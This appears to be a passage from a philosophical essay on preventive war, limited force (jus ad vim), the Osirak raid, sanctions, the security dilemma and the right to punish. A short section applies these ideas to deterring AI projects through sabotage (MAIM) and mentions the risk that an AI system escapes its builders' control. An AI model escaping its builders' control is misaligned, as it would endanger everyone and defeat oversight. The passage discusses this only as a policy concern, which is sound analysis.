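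The war looks preventive at best, because the reasons the United States has published refer to continuing dangers and not to a particular attack that Iran was about to launch. Luban's exception might then cover Israel, if Iran met his conditions for a rogue state and an Iranian attack was very likely, but it would not cover the United States acting on Israel's behalf. The danger to American forces gives the United States its own claim, but a weaker one, since otherwise a country could acquire a right to preventive war by stationing troops within an enemy's range. McMahan would add that many of the Iranian soldiers who died may have had no part in planning any attack.

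Later fighting has made the legal claims harder to separate. ANI's *Iran Cites UN Self-Defence for Retaliatory Strikes on US* (2026) reports that in June, after American forces hit air defenses near the Strait of Hormuz, Iran invoked Article 51 for its own strikes on American bases. *Iran slams US attack on Larak as war crime* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that after an American strike on Larak Island, Iran demanded that the Security Council act and warned that it would hit back. An attack in June or August may justify a response, but it cannot justify the decision to start the war in February.

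The two governments were still arguing about that decision in November. EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said future risks alone do not justify self-defense, while American officials cited the protection of their forces and Israel. Araghchi is right about the law, but the United States also claims that Iran had already attacked. To support that claim, it would need to show which attacks were still going on when the war began, and why stopping them required a war.

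## Do measures short of war need a lower threshold?

In June 2025, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and then stopped. A single raid like this may kill far fewer people than a preventive war, so perhaps a state may order a raid for a weaker reason or on less evidence.

In a new preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* in 2006, Walzer suggested that the rules for smaller uses of force should be more permissive than the rules for war, but not overly so. No-fly zones, single air strikes and CIA operations count as acts of war in international law, but he thought it common sense that they differ greatly from an invasion or a large bombing campaign, whose effects are often catastrophic and hard to predict. He called the rules for these smaller uses of force *jus ad vim*, by analogy with *jus ad bellum*, the traditional rules for going to war.

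### Rules for limited force

Brunstetter and Braun (2013), in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, turned Walzer's suggestion into a set of criteria. They had in mind American drone strikes, which had increased sixfold in Pakistan under President Obama. The strikes hit places where the local authorities could not or would not deal with terrorists, but where nobody had declared war. Brunstetter and Braun take the traditional criteria for war and adjust them:

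| | War | Limited force |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Serious aggression or atrocities | Also lesser wrongs, such as kidnapping citizens or attacking an embassy |
| Last resort | War must be better than every peaceful option | Some diplomacy or policing must come first, but the test is less exacting |
| Harm to civilians | A grave cause can justify some unintended harm | Stricter limits, because the provocation is smaller |
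| Aim | May include defeating the enemy | Ending a specific threat |
| Authority | A state may act alone in self-defense | Normally requires Security Council approval |
| Escalation | No separate rule | The force must not be likely to lead to war |

The escalation rule is new. If a limited strike has a high probability of leading to war, the government must justify it under the stricter rules for war and keep reassessing the risk as events unfold. Brunstetter and Braun don't specify what probability counts as high. They also suggest an exception for weapons of mass destruction. In their view, if Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons and limited strikes had a good chance of preventing this, a state should try the strikes even if their failure would lead to war.

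Brunstetter developed the theory in a 2021 book, *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*. Christian Nikolaus Braun (2022) explains in *But Is It Good Enough?* that the book adds a "Rubicon assessment", in which a government that already has grounds for some force asks how much it can use without setting off a conventional war. Brunstetter accepts that limited force can seldom produce a just peace, so he sets a lower goal he calls truncated victory, which means containing an urgent threat or combining force with diplomacy to restore a modest degree of order.

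One worry is that a lower threshold will lead to more force. C. A. J. Coady objects that any resort to political violence, however small, should be genuinely reluctant. Brunstetter and Braun share some of this concern, noting that American officials at first used drones only against senior leaders but later also struck people whose behavior merely looked suspicious. Samuel Moyn argues in *Humane* that restraint can prolong a war. The Obama administration required near-certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, and Moyn thinks this led many critics to stop asking whether the war should continue.

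### Are the ordinary principles enough?

Helen Frowe thinks the new rules are redundant. Necessity and proportionality already imply that a smaller good can justify a small strike, since it does less harm than a war. She restates the point in a short reply to Brunstetter (2016), in *Jus ad Vim*. In her view, proportionality already includes the harms of escalation, and the traditional criteria apply throughout a conflict as well as at its start.

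Brunstetter answers that Frowe relies on a theory of individual liability that is too impractical for international politics. He thinks we judge policing by one set of standards and war by another, and that drone strikes fall into a gray area between them. Frowe replies that this gray area exists only in law. In *The Just War Framework*, she argues that a single set of principles governs all harm that people have not consented to. She seems right that the gray area is only legal, because a drone strike can be morally right or wrong before anyone writes new rules for it, even if lawyers disagree about which body of law covers it.

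Two hypothetical strikes show what the escalation rule adds to ordinary proportionality. The first would save 500 lives in expectation and kill 10 people, with a 5 percent chance of starting a war that would kill 20,000. Although war is unlikely, the risk adds 1,000 expected deaths, so proportionality already forbids the strike. The second would save 5,000 lives in expectation and kill 10 people, with a 60 percent chance of starting a border war that would kill 500. That makes 310 expected deaths, about one for every 16 lives saved, and proportionality may well allow it. But the escalation rule requires the second strike to meet the criteria for war, and it will fail if the original provocation was too minor to be a just cause for war.

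That verdict is hard to defend in principle. The rule may still be useful in practice, because a government can plan its own strike in detail and give too little thought to what happens next. Frowe could accept the rule as a safeguard against careless estimates without agreeing that limited force is governed by separate moral principles.

### The raid on Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was about as small as a preventive attack can be. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli planes dropped 16 bombs on the unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad and destroyed it in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

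Israel defended the raid the next day in its *Letter Dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It said reliable sources had shown that Iraq designed the reactor to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel. It also said that the reactor would start operating in July or September, and that bombing it after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people. Israel said it had chosen a Sunday because it expected the foreign experts to be away, and wrongly added that none of them had been harmed.

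Few governments accepted this. One delegate told the UN Security Council that Israel could not claim self-defense because it faced no imminent attack. The Council unanimously condemned the raid in *Resolution 487 (1981)* as a clear violation of the UN Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. It noted that Iraq had accepted international safeguards on its nuclear activities and called on Israel to do the same. The United States voted for the resolution but blocked any punishment.

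The raid would probably fail Brunstetter and Braun's criteria too. It killed few people, and escalation was unlikely because Iraq was already fighting Iran. But Israel had no Security Council approval, and the exception for weapons of mass destruction applies to a state that is about to acquire them. Israel's head of military intelligence thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a bomb, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin acted on a worst-case estimate of one to two years.

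The ordinary principles are more favorable to Israel. Suppose a nuclear attack would have killed 100,000 people, and the raid made one less likely by a tenth of a percentage point. The raid then saved 100 lives in expectation, or about nine for each person it killed. Proportionality does not in itself require UN approval, and if Allhoff is right that imminence is only a sign of necessity, the attack need not be imminent. So the rules that Walzer wanted to be more permissive forbid a raid that the ordinary principles might allow. Whether they do allow it depends on whether Israel had good reason to think the raid would make an attack less likely, and whether it had a less harmful way to achieve this.

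In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the raid set off a secret nuclear weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had wanted to use Osirak to develop skills it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor without inspections, and had not intended to make plutonium for weapons there.

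Supporters of the raid say that without it, Saddam Hussein might have had nuclear weapons by the 1991 Gulf War. Braut-Hegghammer's findings don't rule this out, because Saddam might have started a weapons program even without the raid. But they undermine the claim that the raid ended the danger, since it was the Gulf War that interrupted Iraq's program. Begin could not have known this in 1981, but he could have foreseen that an attack might make Iraq more determined to get a bomb. A fair estimate of the raid's benefits had to allow for that.

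### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Braut-Hegghammer suggested in 2011 that air strikes are most likely to work against countries with little nuclear technology. Strikes might speed up the nuclear program of a country like Iran, which could already produce material for a bomb.

The strikes of June 2025, which Israel began and the United States joined, left this question open because they made Iran's program harder to observe. According to Xu (2025) in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, inspectors still could not verify in mid-September what had happened to about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, because they had been unable to inspect key sites since the attacks. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, this time striking Iran's political and military leaders and its missile program as well as its nuclear program (D'Alessandra, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury and the International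 Law on the Use of Force*).

This suggests that a government estimating the risk of escalation should consider its own future conduct as well as the enemy's, though it does not prove that the first strikes caused the war. If a strike fails, or leaves the attacker less sure of what the enemy has, the attacker may want to strike again. Feser (2025), writing the day after the American raid, warned that an erratic leader can be drawn into a wider war without intending one.

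The word "limited" can also be applied too broadly. First Things' *Just War Theory and Epic Fury* describes the 2026 campaign as restricted because there was no sign of a ground invasion. Walzer counted large bombing campaigns as war, so he would presumably not have judged this one by the looser rules. A government that wanted those rules to apply would have a reason to describe its campaign the same way First Things does.

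### The no-fly zones over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States, Britain and, for some years, France barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq and later from the south. They did this to protect Kurds and Shia Muslims, whom Saddam Hussein's forces had recently attacked. Their air patrols continued until the 2003 invasion.

The case for other-defense was much stronger for the allied patrols over Iraq than for Israel's strike on Osirak, because the victims were identifiable and the danger to them did not depend on a forecast about a weapon Iraq had yet to build. The allies could also end the patrols at any time, an option Israel did not have once it had bombed the reactor.

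But the zones did cause harm. Coady points to the deaths of civilians and many Iraqi soldiers, and to much damage to property. The patrols went on for twelve years, so this harm accumulated, and the arrangement set no conditions for ending them. Brunstetter and Frowe both think a state must keep reassessing an operation like this. They would probably disagree mainly about authority, since no Security Council resolution expressly authorized the zones.

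No-fly zones can also expand into wider missions. In Libya in 2011, NATO began by protecting civilians and went on to pursue regime change. That shift required a new justification under the escalation rule, and also under ordinary proportionality, because both the harm and the goal had changed.

### Sanctions, export controls and sabotage

A state can also try to stop a dangerous program without open military force. These measures differ in who suffers and in whether the state can reverse them:

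| Measure | Who bears most of the harm | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a whole economy | Ordinary civilians | It can lift them, but deaths and lasting illness remain |
| Sanctions on particular officials | People who are more likely to be liable | Mostly |
| Export controls | Businesses and researchers with peaceful uses for the goods | Mostly, by resuming sales |
| Sabotage of equipment | The program's owners, and anyone hurt by accident | Only by paying for repairs |
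| Killing scientists | The scientists and their families | No |

Sanctions can do as much harm as some wars. *Harming to Help?* (Baumert 2018) summarizes the political philosopher James Pattison's discussion of the broad UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s. Sanctions like these can kill people by causing severe shortages of food and medicine. They also seem to use civilians as a means, because the suffering is meant to pressure the government.

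Pattison replies that a state may intend this suffering as an immediate goal while its deeper motive is to reduce harm overall, and that this can make sanctions permissible. Students in a class with him worried that good motives could then excuse terrible conduct. He answered that proportionality would still set a limit, but he didn't make clear where. He also argues that sanctions may distribute harm more fairly than the alternatives, since war falls heavily on soldiers and doing nothing may abandon a persecuted minority. That is plausible when sanctions make everyone slightly poorer, but not when they cause malnutrition, which is most dangerous to people who are already weak.

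Export controls are easier to justify. A country that declines to sell reactor fuel is withholding help, and it usually needs less reason for that than for stopping other people from trading. France had some control over the fuel for Iraq's Osirak reactor. It planned to deliver 72 kilograms of enriched uranium in stages, and the agreement reportedly allowed no more than 24 kilograms in Iraq at once. If inspectors had caught Iraq misusing the reactor, France could have stopped deliveries. Such controls are much less effective once a country can make the material itself.

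Sabotage can be precise. In April 1979, a bomb that many attribute to Israeli agents destroyed parts of the Osirak reactor while they were still in France. The sabotage led France to require that its own staff supervise the reactor for ten years. But in June 1980, an Egyptian scientist working on Iraq's nuclear program was killed, allegedly also by Israeli agents. On McMahan's account, he was liable to be killed only if he was responsible for an unjust threat, which is doubtful if the weapons program did not yet exist. Secrecy also makes sabotage and assassination hard to review afterward, because a government that denies responsibility does not have to defend its evidence.

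### Must a state try these measures first?

In his *Introduction* (2018) to a set of essays on alternatives to war, Pattison takes "last resort" to mean that military action must be preferable to all the other options. People often take it to mean that a state must try everything else before it fights. In an interview with Krzyzaniak (2018), *The Alternatives to War*, Pattison applied the same comparison to the alternatives themselves. A state should ask whether sanctions are better than both doing nothing and diplomacy. It need not impose sanctions that would starve people just to say it tried them. Pattison still thinks the comparison makes war harder to justify, because governments have many more options than they usually consider.

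A milder measure is often worth trying first because a state that tries it can still use force later. Suppose a strike today has an 80 percent chance of stopping a weapons program. Six months of diplomacy has a 30 percent chance, and if it fails, a strike has a 70 percent chance. Starting with diplomacy stops the program 79 percent of the time, almost as often as striking today, and 30 percent of the time no strike is needed. But if the delay cut the later strike's chance to 20 percent, starting with diplomacy would work only 44 percent of the time.

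Israel claimed to be in the second position in 1981, saying it had to act before the reactor started up because bombing it later would contaminate Baghdad. An analyst at the US Congressional Research Service later judged it very unlikely that an attack on the working reactor would have exposed people in Baghdad to lethal radiation, though it might have exposed some people at the site. If that is right, Israel had more time to press France for tighter controls than it claimed.

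## Can building defensive power make a defender a legitimate target?

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor because of what Iraq might later do with it. Governments often fear a neighbor that is arming, and the neighbor may be arming only because it fears them. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defines it as the fact that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

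A person can put bars on his windows without threatening anyone, but countries can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet for use against Britain, but the British often forgot how vulnerable Germany already was to the British navy.

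### When a defense looks like a threat

Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own.

Whether an arms race levels off depends on how strongly each government responds to the other's spending. Suppose each feels safe again after spending half as much as its rival just added. If one government spends an extra $100 million, its rival adds $50 million, the first then adds $25 million, and the total never reaches $200 million. If each government instead needs to spend 20 percent more than its rival added, each increase is larger than the last and the race has no natural end.

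The balance between offense and defense also affects whether a frightened government should strike first. Suppose a country would suffer 10 units of harm in a war if it struck first and 40 if its enemy did. Counting only its own losses, it does better to wait unless the chance of an enemy attack is above 25 percent. If new weapons change those losses to 3 and 60, the threshold drops to 5 percent. If defense is so strong that the country would lose 30 by attacking and 20 by being attacked, it always does better to wait. A government that saw a 10 percent chance of attack would therefore strike first only in the second case. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason to fear an attack.

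In 1914, the armies on both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. Their navies expected mines, submarines and coastal guns to defeat an attacker, so they began the war on the defensive. The armies were wrong, since trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored defense, but their belief still hurried them into war.

A larger offensive advantage may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst somewhere in the middle, and their welfare rises again as the advantage shifts further toward offense.

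Jervis's other variable is whether other countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Combining the two gives four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | Arming causes alarm, but each side can still be fairly safe |
| Weapons look different | Aggression is tempting, but preparations for it give some warning | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful |

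Fixed fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive weapon, because they cannot be used to invade anyone. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even fortifications can help an aggressor. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies. The forts would have endangered those countries by preventing France from coming to their aid.

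This is a particular problem for third-party defenders, because a country that has promised to fight anyone who attacks its allies needs forces that can cross borders, and those look much like an aggressor's. A country that protects only itself may be able to rely on forts and short-range aircraft.

Even a missile shield can threaten a rival. Suppose two rivals have 100 nuclear missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 15. The shield is of little use against an attack by all 100. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 10. The owner can now start a nuclear war and escape retaliation, so the rival has reason to be afraid even if the owner wants only to protect its people.

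Jervis notes that this worry was one reason for the 1970s agreements limiting missile defenses. It also explains why some supporters of arms control opposed shields around cities but favored shields around missile bases, which protect only the ability to retaliate.

### What has the builder done wrong?

Good reason to fear a country's weapons does not by itself make it permissible to attack that country. Permissibility depends largely on whether the people who would suffer the attack are liable, and having weapons is only part of what matters. "Liable" here means liable to some proportionate force, which may be much less than death. The main accounts of liability seem to imply the following about a government that arms.

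| What the government does | Culpability | Causal | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires weapons, with no hostile plans | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Acquires them for an unjust attack | Liable, at least once it acts on the plan | Not liable until it is about to attack | Liable if the plan raises the risk and only force now can prevent the attack |
| Threatens to attack unless others give up something they are entitled to | Liable | Not liable until it is about to attack | Liable on the same conditions |
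| Ignores other people's reasonable fear | To blame, but probably not liable | Not liable | Not liable unless the weapons are themselves about to cause harm |
| Disables other people's defenses without justification | Liable if it has no excuse | Liable | Liable |

The capacity to harm others cannot by itself make someone liable to attack. If it could, two equally armed countries would each be liable to attack by the other, and anyone who owns a kitchen knife would be liable too. A supporter of the responsibility account might compare keeping missiles to driving a car, since both expose other people to a small risk. But Conscientious Driver becomes liable only when his car is out of control and about to kill someone. By the same reasoning, a missile owner would become liable when a missile launches by accident, not when he buys it.

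A hostile plan changes the answer even if the weapons are the same. On Ferzan's view, buying a missile could be the first step of the aggression if the buyer plans to attack with it, but not if the buyer wants it for protection. Outsiders usually see the purchase but not the plan. They also have to consider whom their response would kill, since McMahan's point about soldiers who know nothing of their government's plans applies to technicians at a missile factory. Destroying the missiles while the factory is empty is much easier to justify than an attack that would kill the technicians.

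A country's case for striking first depends partly on what it must do to avoid the threatened harm. A country that promises to fight back against an invader threatens nobody unjustly, as long as the force would be proportionate. If it promises to destroy the invader's cities, it threatens innocent people, who cannot control what their government does. But their government can normally avoid that harm by not invading, so it hardly needs to strike first. A country that is told "give us the river or we will bomb you" has a far stronger case for using force, because it can avoid the bombs only by giving up what belongs to it.

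Reckless builders are harder to judge. A government might know that its neighbors are afraid and be able to reassure them easily, but not bother. It resembles the person who points a toy gun at a stranger, except that it may not want anyone to be afraid. If Clark's view extends to this case, the officials responsible would keep their right not to be attacked but lose some of their standing to complain when a neighbor makes a reasonable mistake. Ordinary citizens, who had no part in the decision, would keep all their claims.

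Jamming a neighbor's radar or wrecking its air defenses wrongs the people they protect, whether or not an attack follows. A missile shield is different because it doesn't damage anything of the rival's. It only ends the rival's ability to retaliate, and we doubt that anyone has a right to have other people stay vulnerable. We don't think a man who buys a bulletproof vest wrongs his enemies. But the police can still arrest him, and states have no such police above them. It seems reasonable for the rival to object and to build more missiles, but not to kill the engineers building the shield.

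An agreement between the two countries not to build shields can change this, because a country that then builds one breaks its promise as well as alarming its rival. On McMahan's view, the breach could make the builder liable to some force if it also increased the danger of an unjust attack.

### An innocent builder and a frightened neighbor

Suppose Norland buys missiles only to deter invasion. Its neighbor, Sudland, intercepts an order to fire them on Friday. A criminal has forged the order, but it matches everything Sudland's analysts know about real ones, and there seems to be no time to investigate further. On Thursday, Sudland sends bombers to destroy the missiles and their crews.

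Sudland's leaders are in the same position as Homeowner when she mistakes the innocent twin for a murderer. On McMahan's and Quong's accounts, they and their pilots are therefore liable, and Norland may shoot the bombers down. On the culpability account, they are not liable, because nobody in Sudland is to blame. Norland's gunners could then appeal only to a prerogative, which is harder to invoke when defending strangers, as most soldiers are.

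When Norland's fighters take off, the pilots from Sudland will think this confirms that Norland was ready for war. They too have good evidence that they are protecting their families, so both sides fight with some justification. The sides are still not morally equal, because the facts also justify Norland's defense. A neutral country that had seen only the forged order might sincerely join the wrong side.

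Now suppose Norland sees Sudland fueling its bombers on Wednesday and considers striking first. An attack really is coming, so a first strike would be pre-emptive. But if Norland knows about the forgery and could expose it in time, force is unnecessary. A simple denial will not be enough, since a government planning an attack would deny it too. Norland has to offer something an aggressor would find hard to imitate, such as letting inspectors into its missile bases.

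Inspection can help a great deal. Suppose Sudland thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Norland plans to attack, and inspectors would find signs of any such plan 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent, which is well below the 25 percent threshold in the first example of striking first but still above the 5 percent threshold in the second. In the second example, a first strike is so decisive that Sudland still has a selfish reason to attack after a clean report, but it has no good moral reason, because there is about a 92 percent chance that it would be killing people whose government planned nothing.

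Openness also has risks, because inspectors who learn where a country's missiles are may help an enemy destroy them. A weak country therefore has more reason for secrecy than a strong one. Limiting the weapons themselves avoids some of this problem. In 1933, President Roosevelt proposed that all nations give up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, which would have made their defenses much stronger without requiring them to trust each other's intentions.

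If necessity can require a defender to bring a Taser instead of a gun, it can plausibly require a government to choose the less frightening of two equally effective defenses. How much extra burden it must accept depends on how likely the more frightening defense is to start a war. A government that refuses an easy way to reassure its neighbors is partly responsible if they mistake its defenses for a threat, but this doesn't make its soldiers legitimate targets.

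### When governments attack nuclear programs

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when governments attack a country that is trying to acquire nuclear weapons. They collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They expected a country to seem more threatening if it had already fought the potential attacker, had a highly autocratic government, or had different foreign policy interests from the potential attacker.

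Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical tests broadly supported this. They found that governments were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. The finding about retaliation deserves some caution because actual attacks are rare, so the study relies partly on plans that nobody carried out, and fear of retaliation may be one reason those plans were dropped.

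Autocracy and divergent interests may be useful evidence of danger, but neither is a step toward an attack. An autocracy that builds up its defenses with no plan to attack could therefore be in danger however carefully it behaves. It also cannot count on its army to protect an unfinished nuclear program.

### The case against having an army

Building defensive power may be wrong even if it makes nobody liable to attack. Dobos (2020), in *Ethics, Security, and The War-Machine*, rejects the common assumption that if some wars are justified, it must be permissible to maintain the army needed to fight them. An army imposes burdens every year, whether or not it ever fights a just war. Parkin (2020), in *The Morality of Militarization*, calls the subject of Dobos's book *jus ante bellum*, the justice of preparing for war.

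An army can harm its own soldiers, because training people to kill and obey can damage them morally. It also endangers citizens, since it can seize power, and Dobos thinks no country is entirely safe from a coup. Neighbors are harmed too when their fear of a surprise attack leads them to attack first. To see how such risks might compare with the benefits, suppose that each year an army has a 1 percent chance of staging a coup and a 0.5 percent chance of preventing an invasion. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one coup is about 39 percent, and the chance that the army prevents at least one invasion is about 22 percent. Whether such an army is worth having depends on how much worse an invasion would be than a coup.

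The natural reply is that people have duties to protect their fellow citizens, and sometimes strangers, and so must set up institutions that can do so. This is a good reason to have an army where there is a real danger and an army would help, but a much weaker one for a country with no plausible enemies. Matthew Malcolm, a serving soldier who reviewed Dobos's book, notes that Dobos does not claim permanent armies are always unjustifiable, and thinks he succeeds in making their justification an open question.

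If Bowen and Goodrich are right that acting impermissibly is enough for liability, Dobos's argument has the strange implication that maintaining an unjustified army could make a government liable to some force, even if it never threatened anyone. Most people would presumably accept protests or perhaps sanctions against such a government, but not bombing.

### Iran's warning about preparations

On January 6, 2026, Iran's new Defense Council said the country would not limit itself to responding after an attack (Iran International's *Iran warns it may act before an attack* (2026)). The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said Iran would act on "any objective signs of a threat" (JURIST's *Iran warns US against military action in aftermath of Venezuela operation* (2026)). Neither statement made clear what would count as such a sign. The Strategist's *Iran is rewriting its rules of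 war* (2026) warned that Iran might mistake a routine exercise, a cyber intrusion or a hawkish speech for the start of an attack.

Iran's fear proved correct when the United States and Israel attacked 53 days later. If their forces were visibly getting ready in late February, an Iranian strike on those forces might have passed Walzer's test for pre-emption. But a public warning that preparations could trigger an attack gives an enemy that is preparing only to defend itself a reason to strike before Iran misreads its preparations.

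Iranian officials went further after the war began. In August, according to Azizi's *Iran’s Emerging “Offensive Doctrine” is Becoming Clearer*, an adviser to the Supreme Leader called for a "preemptive and calculated" response to threats, and the army spokesman, Mohammad Akraminia, cited a July 17 strike on an American base in Jordan as an example. Azizi infers that even preparations for an attack could now trigger an Iranian response. However, *Iran Rolls Out Offensive Strategy in Face of US Threat* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, says the doctrine does not necessarily involve pre-emptive strikes. In November, the army was still describing its doctrine as offensive, according to Press TV's *Iran to pursue ‘offensive’ military doctrine, geographically unrestricted response to aggression* (2026).

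The two accounts of the Jordan strike also differ on timing. Sputnik places it before the United States joined an Israeli attack on Iran. If American forces had not yet joined the fighting, the strike was pre-emptive only if they were about to do so. If their attacks on Iran were already under way, Iran was fighting back.

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that additional American forces sent to bases in the region could become targets. This warning is more reasonable than it would have been in 2024, because the United States has since attacked Iran more than once. But Iran cannot tell from the reinforcements' arrival alone whether they are there for another attack or only to protect the Gulf states. Rezaei also warned that no oil would leave the Gulf if Iran's neighbors joined in American economic pressure. That threat is harder to justify,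 since economic pressure is not an armed attack.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A similar argument has arisen about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that may soon exist, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that rivals would sabotage a state that tried to dominate others by building superintelligent AI. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and end with physical attacks on data centers. They argue that if every state expects this, none will try. They deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

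A project of this kind resembles a missile shield. Its builders might want only to be safe, but success could leave every other country unable to defend itself. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a data center is training a system for medicine or for military dominance, so AI belongs in the top row of Jervis's table. But a project that might escape its builders' control could endanger everyone even if nobody has hostile plans. If that danger is serious and the builders ignore it, they are reckless about causing harm, not merely fear, and the responsibility account gives a stronger case for stopping them. Disabling the project's computers would be far easier to justify than killing the people who run them.

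*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such an arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. It cites earlier sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but they are weak evidence for mutual deterrence because the saboteurs were trying to stop a program rather than reach a balance with the country running it.

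*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds some merit in mutual deterrence, since it would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up, but its main objection is the risk of escalation. Better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible, and states would then have to rely on threatening missile strikes. Protecting a data center from hackers is almost purely defensive, yet it could leave a frightened rival with no option between doing nothing and bombing the building.

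## May a defender also punish?

A defender with enough power to stop attacks usually has enough to punish the attackers afterward. Defense averts a threat, whereas punishment responds to a wrong already committed. A passer-by who knocks a mugger down to free his victim is defending the victim, but if she kicks him after he has surrendered because she thinks he deserves it, she is punishing him. His liability to defensive force does not extend to the kick, because the threat is over.

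Ferzan points out in *Self-Defense and the State* that defense and punishment also allow different amounts of force. American law lets people kill to prevent a rape, a kidnapping or a robbery, but executing someone for rape is unconstitutional, and hardly anyone would support executing a robber. Someone who punishes in the name of defense may therefore kill people who deserved only prison.

Ferzan discusses Bernhard Goetz, who had been mugged before and shot four youths on the New York subway after one of them asked him for five dollars. If Goetz had good reason to think they were about to rob or kill him, he could claim self-defense. But supporters who say the youths got what they deserved must show that they deserved to be shot. The same distinction applies to Judy Norman. Anyone who thinks death is too harsh a penalty for beating one's wife should not defend her shooting of her husband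 as punishment, though it may still have been justified as protection against the next attack.

### Deterrence

Punishment can also prevent future harm, which makes it look more like defense. Jailing a mugger keeps him off the street, and in that respect resembles preventive detention. It may also deter other muggers, but then he suffers to stop threats that other people pose. On Quong's distinction, this exploits him, because his suffering is useful only as an example.

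Victor Tadros argues that wrongdoers have a duty to protect their victims against future wrongs, and that punishing them as a deterrent makes them fulfill this duty. This explains why we may not frame an innocent man, who has no such duty, even if his punishment would deter people just as well. It is less clear that a mugger's duty extends to protecting people he has never met.

Deterrence is a poor explanation of defense. Ferzan reports the legal scholar Sanford Kadish's argument that a rule based on deterrence could permit retaliation as well as defense. Such a rule could also forbid a victim from killing her attacker if doing so would deter nobody in the long run.

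Punishing to deter also gives weak enforcers a reason to be harsh. Suppose a thief gains $100 from each theft, and his neighbors catch him one time in ten. To make theft unprofitable on average, they must take more than $1,000 from him each time they catch him. If they caught him half the time, anything over $200 would be enough.

### Locke's argument

The classic case for private punishment comes from Locke's *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690). Locke imagines a state of nature, in which people have no common authority to judge their disputes. A law of nature, which they can discover by reason, still forbids them to harm others in their life, health, liberty or possessions.

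Locke argues that the law of nature would be "in vain" if nobody had the power to enforce it, so somebody in the state of nature must have that power. Since people there are equals with no authority over one another, whatever one person may do to enforce the law, everyone may do. Locke concludes that everyone, including people the crime did not affect, may punish offenders.

For Locke, punishment must be proportionate to the offense and may serve only reparation and restraint, in which he includes deterrence. Only the injured person has a right to reparation, though others may help him collect it. A magistrate can therefore pardon a criminal but cannot cancel what the criminal owes his victim.

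Locke held that every person has a natural right to punish wrongdoers, though he expected readers to find this "a very strange doctrine". He defended it by pointing out that states punish foreigners for crimes committed on their territory, although the foreigners never agreed to their laws. He concluded that states must get this power from their citizens, who could not give it unless they already had it by nature.

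The first argument has two weaknesses. Equality implies only that either everyone may punish or nobody may, and a law without punishment could still be useful, because people could defend themselves, demand compensation and refuse to deal with offenders. The argument about foreigners is better, but visitors might accept a country's laws by entering it. Locke says later in the book that merely traveling on a country's roads can count as tacit consent. The argument about foreigners works best for a pirate or war criminal who has never entered the country that tries him.

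Locke also has to reconcile punishment with natural rights. Pomona College's *Locke on rights* explains that he thinks everyone has a right not to be deprived of life, liberty or possessions, which punishment takes away. In *Locke and the right to punish*, Simmons (1991) defends Locke by arguing that people who violate others' rights forfeit comparable rights of their own, so punishment within that limit does not wrong them, no matter who punishes them.

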